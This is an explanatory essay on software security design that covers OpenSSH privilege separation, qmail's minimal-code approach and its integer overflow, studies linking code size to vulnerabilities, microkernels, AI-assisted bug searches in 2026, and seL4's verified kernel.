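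The boundary failed on a few old operating systems where processes cannot pass file descriptors to one another, so the monitor cannot open a terminal and hand it over. Provos and colleagues had warned in 2003 that, without this feature, privilege separation has to end at login. In October 2026, OpenSSH disclosed that the process serving a logged-in user on these systems still had root privileges, which let the user bypass some of the system's controls, for instance by opening network ports reserved for root. OpenSSH disabled the affected functions and plans to drop support for these systems unless their users help find an alternative.

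A flaw that emerged a month later let strangers log in without a password. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) describe it as critical. It affected Linux systems, such as Alpine Linux, that use musl (a small standard C library) but not PAM (the usual set of add-on modules for checking logins).

These systems store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. To check a login, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An account without a password may have an asterisk in place of the hash, which no password's hash should match. But according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-123158* (2026), musl's hashing function also returned an asterisk when it failed, and an attacker could make it fail on purpose. The two asterisks matched, so the server let the attacker in.

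In the original design, the monitor checks passwords, so it presumably approved these logins itself. The attacker bypassed the boundary without hijacking the child. According to Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026), the attack needed a single connection and worked every time. The default settings kept attackers from logging in as root, but an attacker who got into another account with permission to become root could still do so.

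Miller's announcement, reproduced in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026), came one day after the developers learned of the problem. They hurried because AI agents had recently rediscovered other flaws, sometimes within hours. Four days after the release, *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) reported that botnets and cryptocurrency miners were already using the flaw.

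OpenSSH's developers considered the root cause to be outside their server. Who was at fault doesn't affect the argument about containment, because the monitor relied on the output of musl's hashing function, which puts that function in the TCB. Comparing two hashes is a sensible way to check a password, and returning an asterisk is a sensible way to report an error, so an inspector can see the flaw only by reading the two pieces of code together.

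## qmail and security through little code with few bugs

The mail server qmail relies much less on containment than OpenSSH does. Almost all of qmail's code is trusted, and Bernstein made it secure mainly by writing little code with few bugs.

A mail server accepts messages from local users and other machines, and delivers them to mailboxes or passes them on. It therefore handles both hostile data and private mail. Bernstein started qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail server of the time. He complained that any minor bug in Sendmail's 41,000 lines was a major security risk. Fourteen more holes were discovered in Sendmail in 1996 and 1997. By 2007, more than a million mail servers ran qmail.

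### Fewer bugs, less code, less trusted code

Bernstein described three ways to build a system without security holes. Programmers can make fewer mistakes per line, write fewer lines for the same job, or design the system so that less of its code is trusted. The effects of the first two multiply, because the number of bugs in a program is the number of bugs per line times the number of lines. Reducing the trusted code makes the remaining bugs easier to remove, because programmers can use methods that would take too much work on a larger amount of code.

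To compare the size of programs, Bernstein removed comments and spaces and counted each name, number and punctuation mark as one word. In February 1997, qmail 1.00 had 117,685 words. Sendmail 8.8.5, released a month earlier, had 209,955. He thought differences in features did not explain the gap, because most of the code in both programs did the basic work of a mail server.

qmail and Sendmail differed much more in bugs than in code size. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds for three versions from 1996 to 1998. Even 200 would be fifty times as many, and Sendmail was less than twice qmail's size, so qmail's advantage came mostly from a lower bug rate. The comparison is rough because it covers only known bugs, and Sendmail had more users to find them.

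### How qmail avoided code

One technique in qmail was to let the operating system do work that Sendmail did itself. A Sendmail user can put delivery instructions in a file called .forward, for instance to run a program on each new message. Sendmail checked whether the user was allowed to read that file, since it might be a link to another user's private file. It also had to record who gave each instruction, so that it could run the program under the right account. This took a lot of code, which had quite a few bugs. Bernstein once looked through thousands of files that his own .forward program had created and found that Sendmail had occasionally run it as a different user.

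qmail has no code for these checks. It starts a small delivery program, qmail-local, under the recipient's account, and the operating system then refuses access to any file the recipient may not read. The price is one extra process per delivery.

Bernstein also used the file system as a database. The instructions for a mailing list called efd-friends are in a file named .qmail-efd-friends, so qmail only has to open that file. He did not do the same for the domains the server accepts mail for, because he feared large directories would be slow. He later called it stupid to have written extra code to avoid a slowdown he had never measured.

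Another technique was to avoid parsing, which turns free-form text into structured data. Programs that write such text must quote unusual characters so that the parser does not misread them. Programmers easily miss quoting mistakes, because ordinary inputs work without quoting. An early version of qmail copied the user's account name into the From line without checking for characters such as parentheses, and it passed Bernstein's tests because none of them used a name with those characters.

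qmail's internal files therefore have a very simple format, in which each line starts with a one-character command and a zero byte separates it from the next. Email headers still need real parsing. Bernstein, in *The qmail security guarantee*, explained that he had put all the complicated parts of this into one program, qmail-inject, which runs without special privileges.

### The prize and its exclusions

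In March 1997, Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current version of qmail. He raised the prize to $1,000 in 2007. A group of users had offered a separate $1,000 prize for one year, but nobody claimed it, and they gave the money to the Free Software Foundation.

Bernstein guaranteed that users could not exploit qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data. The guarantee excluded flaws in the operating system, in network protocols and in scripts that users run on their own mail. He thought it silly to blame qmail if the machine was vulnerable before anyone installed qmail. He also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which stop a server from working without stealing anything, and the lack of encryption.

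An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security, because $500 pays for only a few hours of an expert's time. The terms were still useful, since users could see from them what Bernstein was promising and what he was assuming. They contained nothing about how much memory each program could use.

### Why splitting qmail did not isolate it

qmail consists of several programs that run under different accounts, and only two of them run as root. Its documentation boasted that an intruder who controlled five of the others still could not take over the system. By 2007 Bernstein had concluded that minimizing privilege in this way "didn't help at all".

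His example was qmail-remote, which sends mail to other servers. An attacker who hijacked it would not become root, but could steal and corrupt the machine's outgoing mail, which the guarantee rules out. Nearly all of qmail could harm users' files or mail in similar ways. Bernstein admitted that he had not isolated any of the code to make its bugs harmless, so a bug anywhere could have been a security hole.

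He did credit the split with reducing bugs. Each process has only a few variables and cannot access those of other processes, which gives the programmer fewer chances to mix up data.

### Isolating single-source transformations

Bernstein proposed real isolation for code that turns data from one source into one output. His example was the sandboxed image decoder, a program called jpegtopnm that turns a JPEG file into a bitmap, which is a plain grid of pixels. A root process can imprison the decoder before it starts:

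1. It moves the decoder to an empty directory and stops it from opening files or network connections.
2. It gives the decoder a user ID that no other process is using.
3. It stops the decoder from starting other processes and limits its memory.

An attacker who takes control of the decoder can then only choose the picture it writes. The attacker could already do that by sending a JPEG of the picture, so security doesn't depend on finding the decoder's bugs.

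This assumes that the user is willing to let anyone who can influence the JPEG control the whole picture. Bernstein considered this reasonable because he had never heard of anyone wanting to protect parts of a JPEG from one another. But if a website combines a customer's photograph and an official stamp in one file before decoding it, a customer whose part triggers a bug in the decoder can change the stamp. To prevent this, the site would have to decode the two images separately and combine them afterwards.

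The decoder must also exit after each file. If it went on to decode someone else's picture, an attacker who had seized it could alter that one too. The program that displays the picture must cope with malformed output, because a hijacked decoder can write data that no working decoder would. A reader commenting on LWN's *Daniel Bernstein* (2007) recommended checking the output of any isolated component, for example by making sure that an extracted email address looks like one. For a bitmap, the check can be as simple as comparing the number of pixels with the stated width and height.

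Ariel Berkman, following Bernstein's suggestions, rebuilt a standard Unix picture viewer as a series of such filters, which left much less code to trust. A mail server is probably harder to rebuild this way, because its queue manager handles everybody's messages and so is not a single-source transformation.

### The overflow

In May 2005, *64 bit qmail fun* (Guninski, 2005) reported three errors in qmail on 64-bit computers. All three required a process to use more than 4 gigabytes of memory. Guninski exploited one on a FreeBSD machine with a lot of virtual memory by attacking qmail-smtpd, the program that receives mail from the network.

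Bernstein denied that this was a security hole, arguing that "Nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process". Two years later, he described an overflow that Guninski had found as the closest qmail had come to a security hole. He said the standard configuration limited the available memory, but that the same operation could easily have been disastrous in another context.

Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) describes a working attack through qmail-local, the delivery program, which handles the same messages as qmail-smtpd. Every qmail package that Qualys examined limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, to about 7 megabytes on Debian Linux, but none limited the memory of qmail-local.

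The error is an integer overflow. qmail stores the size of a memory block in a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after about 4.3 billion. When text outgrows its block, qmail requests a new one an eighth larger. If the old block is nearly 4 gigabytes, the new size exceeds the maximum and comes out as about half a gigabyte. qmail then copies the old contents into the new block and overwrites the memory beyond it.

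Bernstein had written this memory routine himself because he thought the standard C library encouraged bugs. He credited his own library with making it very easy to avoid both buffer overruns and artificial limits on line length, but the absence of a limit made this overrun possible.

The 2020 attack worked against Debian's default installation on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. An attacker who sent one enormous email could run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. Bernstein replied to Qualys that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended the same to others.

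The attacker did not gain root access because qmail-local never runs as root. The privilege separation that Bernstein had dismissed as unhelpful therefore limited the damage, although the attacker could still read and alter other users' files.

### A flaw in qmail or a broken condition

Bernstein has a reasonable case. His memory limit stops the attack without any change to the code, and Qualys listed it as a defense. Every program depends on its environment in some way, and he had mentioned qmail's assumption about 32-bit sizes on his web page for years. Other people wrote the startup scripts that left qmail-local without a memory limit. They must have known about such limits, since they had set one for qmail-smtpd.

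But the people installing qmail had no clear warning. *Short notes on qmail security guarantee* (Guninski, 2020) pointed out that the installation instructions did not mention memory limits. Solar Designer (2020), a security researcher who tried not to take sides on the prize, replied after searching the files of qmail 1.03 and finding no such condition either. The qmail home page even advertised that only memory limited the length of a header line. The assumption that memory would be limited apparently first appeared in Bernstein's denial of the 2005 report, and the denial mentioned only qmail-smtpd. An administrator could have followed all of qmail's instructions and still been open to the attack.

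The case for calling it a flaw in qmail is stronger, because users cannot be blamed for breaking a condition that nobody had clearly stated. notqmail (2020), a successor project, also treated all three errors as vulnerabilities inherited from qmail 1.03 and fixed them. The repair was also easy, since Qualys added just a few lines to qmail's memory allocator to refuse any single request above about 268 megabytes.

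On either reading, the TCB was larger than Bernstein's word count suggests. If qmail's security depends on a memory limit, the startup script that sets the limit is trusted code. Solar Designer argued that leaving the limit to the operating system made qmail unnecessarily fragile, because forgetting to set it could let an attacker run code, not just stop the server. The risk also grew without any change to qmail, as ordinary servers gained enough memory for the attack.

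### Missing features and expected mistakes

qmail stayed small partly because Bernstein stopped adding to it. He released the last version, 1.03, in June 1998, and it cannot encrypt its connections to other mail servers. In 2007, LWN readers complained that users had to find and apply patches for such features themselves. One reader suggested replacing qmail-smtpd with another program, but another reader objected that the result would be only as secure as the weaker of the two codebases.

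In April 2026, the security company Calif asked an AI model to look for vulnerabilities in a popular, heavily patched version of qmail that Roberto Puzzanghera maintains. According to Calif's *We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail. It found a RCE*, the model took 101 minutes to find a way for an attacker to run commands on the server. The flaw was in a feature from October 2024 that remembers which mail servers have faulty encryption. The feature inserted the other server's name, in quotation marks, into a text command, but the name could itself contain a quotation mark.

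This is the kind of quoting mistake Bernstein had warned about, and his own code did not contain it. Coopersmith (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-41113* that it affected only servers with the feature switched on, and that the attacker's commands ran under the account that sends mail, not as root. But users had added such patches because they needed more than qmail 1.03 could do. Bernstein had shown that a small mail server could have very few bugs, but not that a mail server with the features people now expect could stay as small.

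Bortzmeyer (2010) accused Bernstein of comparing qmail only with Sendmail and ignoring newer rivals such as Postfix, whose good record would have undermined his claims. Wietse Venema assumed he would make mistakes when writing Postfix, so he designed it to limit their effects. In August 2026 he fixed 15 defects found by OpenAI and by Qualys, which had used AI. The worst let attackers crash or overload parts of the server, or get mail past some of the administrator's rules. Venema (2026) noted in *Postfix stable release 3.11.6* that Postfix had more than 150,000 lines of code and that the error rate was still lower than he had designed for.

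Most of these defects were minor errors that would have done little damage in any design, so they were not a hard test of Postfix's safety nets. But more than half had survived in a careful programmer's code for at least twenty years. A design that depends on having no bugs would have needed someone to find them much earlier, in case one was serious.

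## Whether code size and attack surface predict vulnerabilities

The case for a small TCB assumes that less code contains fewer flaws. Comparing qmail with Postfix can't settle whether this is true, because qmail is small, Postfix is large and both have good security records. Researchers have tested the assumption on bigger samples, but they have asked different questions. One is whether larger components have more vulnerabilities in total, which they would even if every line were equally risky. Another is whether they have more per line. A third is whether deleting code removes fewer vulnerabilities than the amount deleted would suggest, which could happen if the flaws are mostly in code that every user needs.

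### Larger components have more vulnerabilities

In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) studied the compiled programs and libraries, or binaries, that make up Windows Vista. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code and 66 publicly known vulnerabilities. The rank correlation between a binary's lines of code and the number of vulnerabilities in it was 0.281, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of all the measures they tried, only the number of edits correlated more strongly, at 0.292. They called these effects small.

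The coefficient probably understates how much size matters. Most binaries had no known vulnerability and so tied for the lowest rank, which limits how high the correlation can go. If 5 percent of the binaries had one vulnerability each, the correlation would be only about 0.38 even if those were the largest 5 percent. With 5 percent vulnerable, a correlation of 0.281 means that a vulnerable binary is larger than a clean one about 87 percent of the time. With 10 percent vulnerable, the figure is 77 percent.

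Size was still a poor guide to where the vulnerabilities were. Zimmermann and colleagues trained models on two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest. A model that combined size, complexity, edits and facts about the developers found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries. A model that used only the list of other binaries each one relies on found two in five. Their explanation was that this list shows what a binary does. Binaries that connect to the internet, for instance, rely on some of the same libraries and are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

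Shin, Meneely and colleagues studied individual files in Firefox and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011). Fewer than 1.4 percent of the files had a known vulnerability. Their models flagged more than 80 percent of these files and less than 25 percent of the others. A reviewer who picked files at random would have to open 80 percent of them to find as many vulnerable ones. The models cut the number of files to open by at least 71 percent, but the number of lines to read by as little as 28 percent, because the flagged files were long.

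The models flagged about 23 percent of the files, which contained about 58 percent of the lines. By a rough calculation, a flagged file was about 13 times as likely to be vulnerable as an unflagged one, but flagged code had only about three times as many vulnerable files per thousand lines as unflagged code. Much of the models' success came from picking out long files. Many measures of complexity, such as the number of paths through a file, also rise with file length, so a correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities may partly reflect size.

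### Vulnerabilities per line vary widely

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have long put security first. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities found in it over seven and a half years back to the releases that introduced them. Code from before the study period made up at least 61 percent of the lines in the last release and accounted for 62 percent of the vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities per line varied enormously between later releases, although these similar percentages suggest a steady rate.

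| OpenBSD release | New or changed lines (millions) | Vulnerabilities found by November 2005 | Vulnerabilities per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 14 | 35 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 20 |
| 2.6 | 1.1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2.7 | 0.8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.6 | 5 | 8 |

Releases 2.4 and 2.8 had the same amount of new code, but one introduced 14 known vulnerabilities and the other none. Across the seven releases, there was almost no correlation between new lines and vulnerabilities (about −0.15). Seven releases are a small sample, and the line counts for releases 2.6 and 2.9 are too high because the developers renamed many files that they had barely changed.

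The location of the flaws is more informative. One kernel directory had 17 of the 140 vulnerabilities, or 12 percent, but at most about 1 percent of the code. Many of them were in the code that handles signals, which interrupt a running program. If OpenBSD's TCB had been reduced to that directory alone, it would have been tiny but would still have had 17 vulnerabilities. As in the toy calculation, the code that has to stay trusted may also be the riskiest.

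*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. The age of code therefore matters as well as its length, probably because people have had longer to find and fix the flaws in old code.

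All these studies count the vulnerabilities people have found, and that number depends on how hard they looked. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server Tomcat. In both projects, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. It is unclear whether the extra people found more flaws or joined because there were more to fix, but either way a count of fixes partly measures effort.

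In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) warned against judging a product's present security by its past bugs. He preferred to ask who had audited it, how thoroughly, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Sendmail, for example, had a terrible security history, but by then its new vulnerabilities were complex and hard to spot.

Uneven effort in searching for vulnerabilities can distort the apparent effect of code size in either direction. Auditors who concentrate on a small, critical component make it look worse per line than a large one that nobody reads. Popular programs tend to be large and attract more searchers, which can make large programs look worse than they are.

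### What deleting code removes

Deleting code avoids some of these problems, because any vulnerability in a deleted function is gone. The number of vulnerabilities a given cut will remove is still uncertain.

Linux distributors enable thousands of optional kernel features because they cannot know which ones each customer needs. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues built smaller kernels automatically in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (2013). They ran a web server for about 15 minutes, recorded which kernel functions it used, and compiled a new kernel with only the options those functions required. The server ran about as fast as before and handled unusual requests equally well.

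They measured the attack surface by following chains of function calls into the kernel, starting from the system calls an ordinary program can make. A kernel function belongs to the attack surface if an attacker who controls such a program can reach it without passing a check for privileges the attacker lacks. For the web server, tailoring cut the attack surface by 82 percent, from 2.4 million lines to 425,000. The number of functions with a known vulnerability from the previous seven years fell by less, from 485 to 203.

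About 13 in every thousand of the remaining functions had a known vulnerability, compared with fewer than 4 in every thousand of the deleted ones. Kurmus and colleagues wrote in their discussion that the remaining functions had fewer on average, but the figures in their table show the opposite. They suspected that the difference in known vulnerabilities arose because people test and audit code more if they use it more. Rarely used code may contain many flaws that nobody has reported. For example, tailoring removed a vulnerability in RDS, a rarely used network protocol, that let a local user take over the machine.

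Deleting the optional code also worked better than isolating it would have. Kurmus and colleagues calculated that perfectly isolating all of Linux's loadable modules from the rest of the kernel would still have left an attack surface of about 2.1 million lines, because most of the code an attacker could reach was in the core kernel.

In *Less is More* (2019), Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis tested code deletion on four web applications, including the blogging program WordPress and the database tool phpMyAdmin. To simulate use, they ran scripts made from online tutorials, along with web crawlers, random clicking and a vulnerability scanner. Then they deleted every function that had not run. This removed 47 percent of the code on average, and 27 of the 69 known vulnerabilities they had located in the applications.

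The benefit depended on where the flaws were. phpMyAdmin lost 12 of its 20 vulnerabilities, many of them in special features such as exporting data in an unusual format. WordPress lost only 2 of 20, because most of its flaws were in core functions such as logins and comments. None of the three cryptographic flaws in the sample went away, because every user needed the code that contained them. Code from outside packages was much easier to delete, because at least 84 percent of it never ran in the three applications that used such packages.

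In *Minimalist* (2023), Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues analyzed source code to work out which functions each application might need. Removing the rest eliminated 18 percent of the code but 38 percent of 45 recent vulnerabilities.

The last column of the table shows the share of known vulnerabilities that remained, divided by the share of code that remained. Deleting lines at random would give a value of about 1.

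| Study | Code removed | Known vulnerabilities removed | Density afterwards relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurmus and colleagues, Linux web server | 82% | 58% (functions) | 2.4 |
| Kurmus and colleagues, Linux file server | 78% | 47% (functions) | 2.4 |
| Amin Azad and colleagues, web applications | 47% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Jahanshahi and colleagues, web applications | 18% | 38% | 0.8 |

Cutting code removed a substantial number of known vulnerabilities in every case, but the amount of code removed poorly predicted how many. The method also requires someone to know in advance what users will do, because features that nobody used during the test are missing if someone needs them later.

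Deletion can also leave an attacker with useful material. Once attackers have partial control of a program, they often build an attack from fragments of code already in it, called gadgets. Amin Azad and colleagues found that deleting functions broke all six known gadget chains in their applications. Other researchers have counted how many gadgets disappear, but removing a thousand gadgets makes a program no safer if the attacker needs only the ten that remain. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) therefore proposed judging the remaining gadgets by quality instead of number.

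### What a microkernel would have stopped

A designer can also keep all the code and move most of it out of the TCB. A microkernel does only the work that ordinary processes cannot do. Device drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as separate processes, each with few privileges. In Linux they are part of the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

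Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined how much damage past Linux flaws would have done in a microkernel-based system. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in the public CVE catalog in late 2017 and imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4, a microkernel with a proof of correctness. They assumed this system ran a bug-free application that depended on the network, stored files and the screen. Two of the researchers separately judged how each flaw would have affected that application, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to judge three of the flaws.

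| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because of the microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| A service it uses stops working | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can steal or alter data in a service it uses | 43 | 38% |
| Full control of the machine, as in Linux | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer have been critical. For a user who needs the application's data protected from both theft and alteration, the relevant figure is 57 percent, because the other flaws still let an attacker steal or alter it.

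The result supports containing code more than shrinking it. One of the flaws was in a wireless device driver. The same driver would have the same flaw on a microkernel, but the attacker would control only the driver, which could do little except talk to the network service and its own users. This protection doesn't require reducing the total amount of code. Isolation can fail, however, if a process has too much hardware access. A hijacked touchscreen driver could use its connection to the phone's other chips to replace the program that starts the kernel, so even a verified kernel would not have helped.

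Several assumptions favor the microkernel. Biggs and colleagues assumed that the application encrypts its files and network traffic, so it need not trust the services that handle them. They admitted this was a best case. They also assumed that the hypothetical operating system had no flaws of its own, but a real one would have new code for passing messages between all the processes, and some of that code would contain bugs. Heiser, who helped create seL4, was also one of the three raters.

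The sample is less varied than it looks. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have catalog numbers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve flaws with almost consecutive numbers all received the same rating, so they may be related flaws in one component. Biggs and colleagues estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but it is larger if many of the flaws are not independent.

Commercial systems built on microkernels have had serious flaws too. In *seL4* (2026), Heiser acknowledged critical vulnerabilities in three of them, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. He still held that a microkernel design greatly reduces the attack surface, but saw it as only a step towards verifying the kernel.

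### What AI searches found in 2026

AI models have changed how thoroughly people can search for vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a model from the AI company Anthropic searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a flaw. It could read the code, run the program and test its hypotheses without further help.

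The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported range was valid, but didn't check the start. An attacker could report a range that started about two billion bytes away, which made the arithmetic overflow. The code then treated the start of the range as both before the gap and after all the data received so far. As a result, OpenBSD deleted the only gap in its list and tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine.

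Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could exploit the flaw. The faulty code dated from 1998, so it was present for nearly all the years that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their 140 vulnerabilities don't include it because nobody had noticed it. The flaw involves only a few short comparisons in one of the most carefully audited operating systems, yet repeated human inspection did not expose it.

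According to Anthropic (2026), its models had identified 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, which had fixed 629. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) put the May totals at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. In about five months, fixes grew more than sixfold, but the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

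Some of the flaws were in code that its designers had kept small or separate. One was in Firecracker, a deliberately minimal program for running virtual machines, and could let a virtual machine write to memory outside its own. Another was in a separate, privileged helper process in dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses. An attacker could overflow the helper's memory by sending an identifier that was too long. wolfSSL, a cryptography library for small devices, had 13 of the public CVE records on Anthropic's list, while its larger rival OpenSSL had one.

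This does not show that small programs are worse, because Anthropic did not search all programs equally. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued in April that such models work best on widely used open-source software, which resembles their training data. The models may miss more in medical devices or industrial controls. OpenSSL may also have had fewer flaws left because others had already searched it thoroughly.

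The searches cannot test whether exposure to attackers predicts vulnerabilities either. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that read raw data from the internet or checked logins might get a 5, and the search started with those files, so most of the flaws would turn up in exposed code even if other code had just as many. Help Net Security also reported that the model had overstated the severity of 13 out of 27 flaws with CVE numbers.

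### Separating language from size

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. The vulnerabilities they found were therefore mostly in programs written in C and C++, which let a program write outside its own data by mistake. Many large, old systems use these languages, so a difference in vulnerabilities between large and small programs can be partly due to language rather than size.

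A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these mistakes, but the programmer can switch off the protection in blocks marked "unsafe". If the only requirement is that memory is never corrupted, the TCB of a Rust program consists mainly of those blocks, the compiler and any C libraries. A program of a million lines might have only a few thousand lines that could break this requirement. Changing the language can shrink a TCB without removing any features.

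The remaining unsafe code still matters. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found a memory error in an unsafe operation in a virtual machine program written in a memory-safe language. Such a program cannot avoid unsafe operations because it has to work directly with the hardware's memory.

Memory safety also does not enforce other security requirements. Anthropic's list includes a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login and become administrators in Rocket.Chat, a chat server written mainly in a memory-safe language. Any line of code that decides who is logged in is trusted for the requirement that only administrators have administrators' powers, whatever language it is written in.

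### Whether cheap search favors small programs

If searching is cheap enough, the defenders of a small program might find every flaw in it. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

An invented example shows how size affects the cost of finding flaws. Suppose that one file in four contains a flaw, that a run costs $20, and that a run on a flawed file has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. About 300 runs on a flawed file then give a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw. A program of 20 files has 5 flaws. Running that many searches on every file costs about $120,000 and has a 77 percent chance of finding all five.

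A program of 2,000 files has 500 flaws. Searching it with the same effort per file costs $12 million and leaves about 25 flaws unfound. An attacker who then searches files at random will spend about $160,000 on average to find one. To get the same 77 percent chance of finding every flaw, the defenders have to search each file about 750 times, which costs about $30 million. That is about 250 times the cost for a program 100 times as large.

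Cheap searches for flaws therefore help the defenders of small programs most. They also lower attackers' costs, but a small program may soon have no flaws left to find, while a large one will probably still have more. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and at the start of November the projects on Anthropic's list had fixed only about one in eight of those reported.

It is less clear that real searches eventually run out of vulnerabilities to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people go on finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. If they do, each fix makes little difference to what an attacker can find next. In response, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD and found that the rate at which people reported old vulnerabilities did fall. But the decline was slow, and the median vulnerability in the original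 code survived for at least 2.6 years after their study began.

The example also assumes that every flaw has some chance of turning up in each run. If a model cannot recognize a certain kind of flaw, a million runs will not find it, and the defenders will see no reports, just as they would for a program without flaws.

A proof can rule out flaws that no searcher would recognize, but the effort it takes rises faster with program size. According to microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), verification effort grows with the square of the amount of code, and the original proof of seL4 took about 12 person-years. At that rate, a program 100 times as large would take 10,000 times as much work, or 120,000 person-years. Even if small programs had no fewer flaws per line than large ones, only small programs would be practical to prove correct by that method.

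## seL4 and what a verified kernel's proof covers

The microkernel seL4 is the most ambitious test of the certifiability premise, which holds that a small trusted part can be shown to be free of flaws. Its developers, a research team in Sydney, proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Isabelle/HOL, the program that checked the proof, lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team eliminated the last "sorry" on July 29, 2009.

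### What stays in the kernel

Microkernel designers follow a minimality rule that the kernel should contain nothing that could run as an ordinary process. Heiser describes seL4 as providing only basic mechanisms for controlling the hardware. It runs threads (sequences of instructions), sets up the memory each program can use, carries messages and signals between programs, limits how much processor time a thread gets, and passes on interrupts and hardware errors. The kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

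seL4 even leaves the management of memory to other programs. When the machine starts, the kernel hands all free memory to the first process, which shares it out. A program that wants a new thread must give the kernel some of its own memory to keep the thread's records in. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and a hostile program can use up only its own share. qmail's safety, by contrast, depended on a memory limit that an administrator could forget to set.

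### Two programs and a channel

A program on seL4 can use only the objects for which it holds a capability. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain that five of the kernel's six system calls require a capability. The sixth only gives up the processor. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, where programs cannot alter or forge them.

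Consider a heating system with two programs. The network program receives temperature settings from the internet, and the heater controller switches the heater on and off. The first process gives them these capabilities:

| Object | Network program | Heater controller |
|---|---|---|
| Network program's memory | Read and write | None |
| Controller's memory | None | Read and write |
| Network card | Read and write | None |
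| Heater | None | Read and write |
| Message channel | Send | Receive |

An attacker who takes over the network program cannot switch the heater on directly or change the controller's memory. The attacker can still send any message through the channel, so the controller has to check each setting. If it refuses to heat the room above 25 degrees, the TCB for that limit includes the controller, the kernel, the hardware and the first process, but not the network program. If the first process mistakenly gave the network program a capability for the heater, the kernel would correctly let the attacker use it.

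Suppose the house also has a wall panel that sends settings through the same channel. The first process can mark each program's capability with a different number, called a badge, which the kernel delivers with every message. The sender cannot forge the badge, so the controller can accept a command such as "switch off the frost protection" only from the panel.

The network card needs a further restriction, because many devices can write to memory without going through the processor. A hijacked driver could use the card to overwrite the controller. The system can prevent this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach.

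Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged service misuses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a printing service can read every file on the machine. If a user asks it to print a colleague's private file, an operating system that checks only the service's rights will allow it. On seL4, a designer can give the service no file access of its own and have users pass it a capability for each file they want printed. The user has no capability for the colleague's file, so the service can't print it.

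### From specification to machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the one before:

1. The abstract specification defines what each system call does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is what the programmers wrote for real machines.
4. The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces and the processor runs.

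Klein and colleagues first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a language that is relatively easy to reason about. A tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL to produce the executable specification. The team could also test the design early by running ordinary programs on the prototype in a simulator.

They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Haskell programs need a runtime, a supporting program that is much bigger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify. Writing the C by hand also let them tune the kernel for speed. They later proved that the kernel's fastpath, an optimized route for common messages, is correct.

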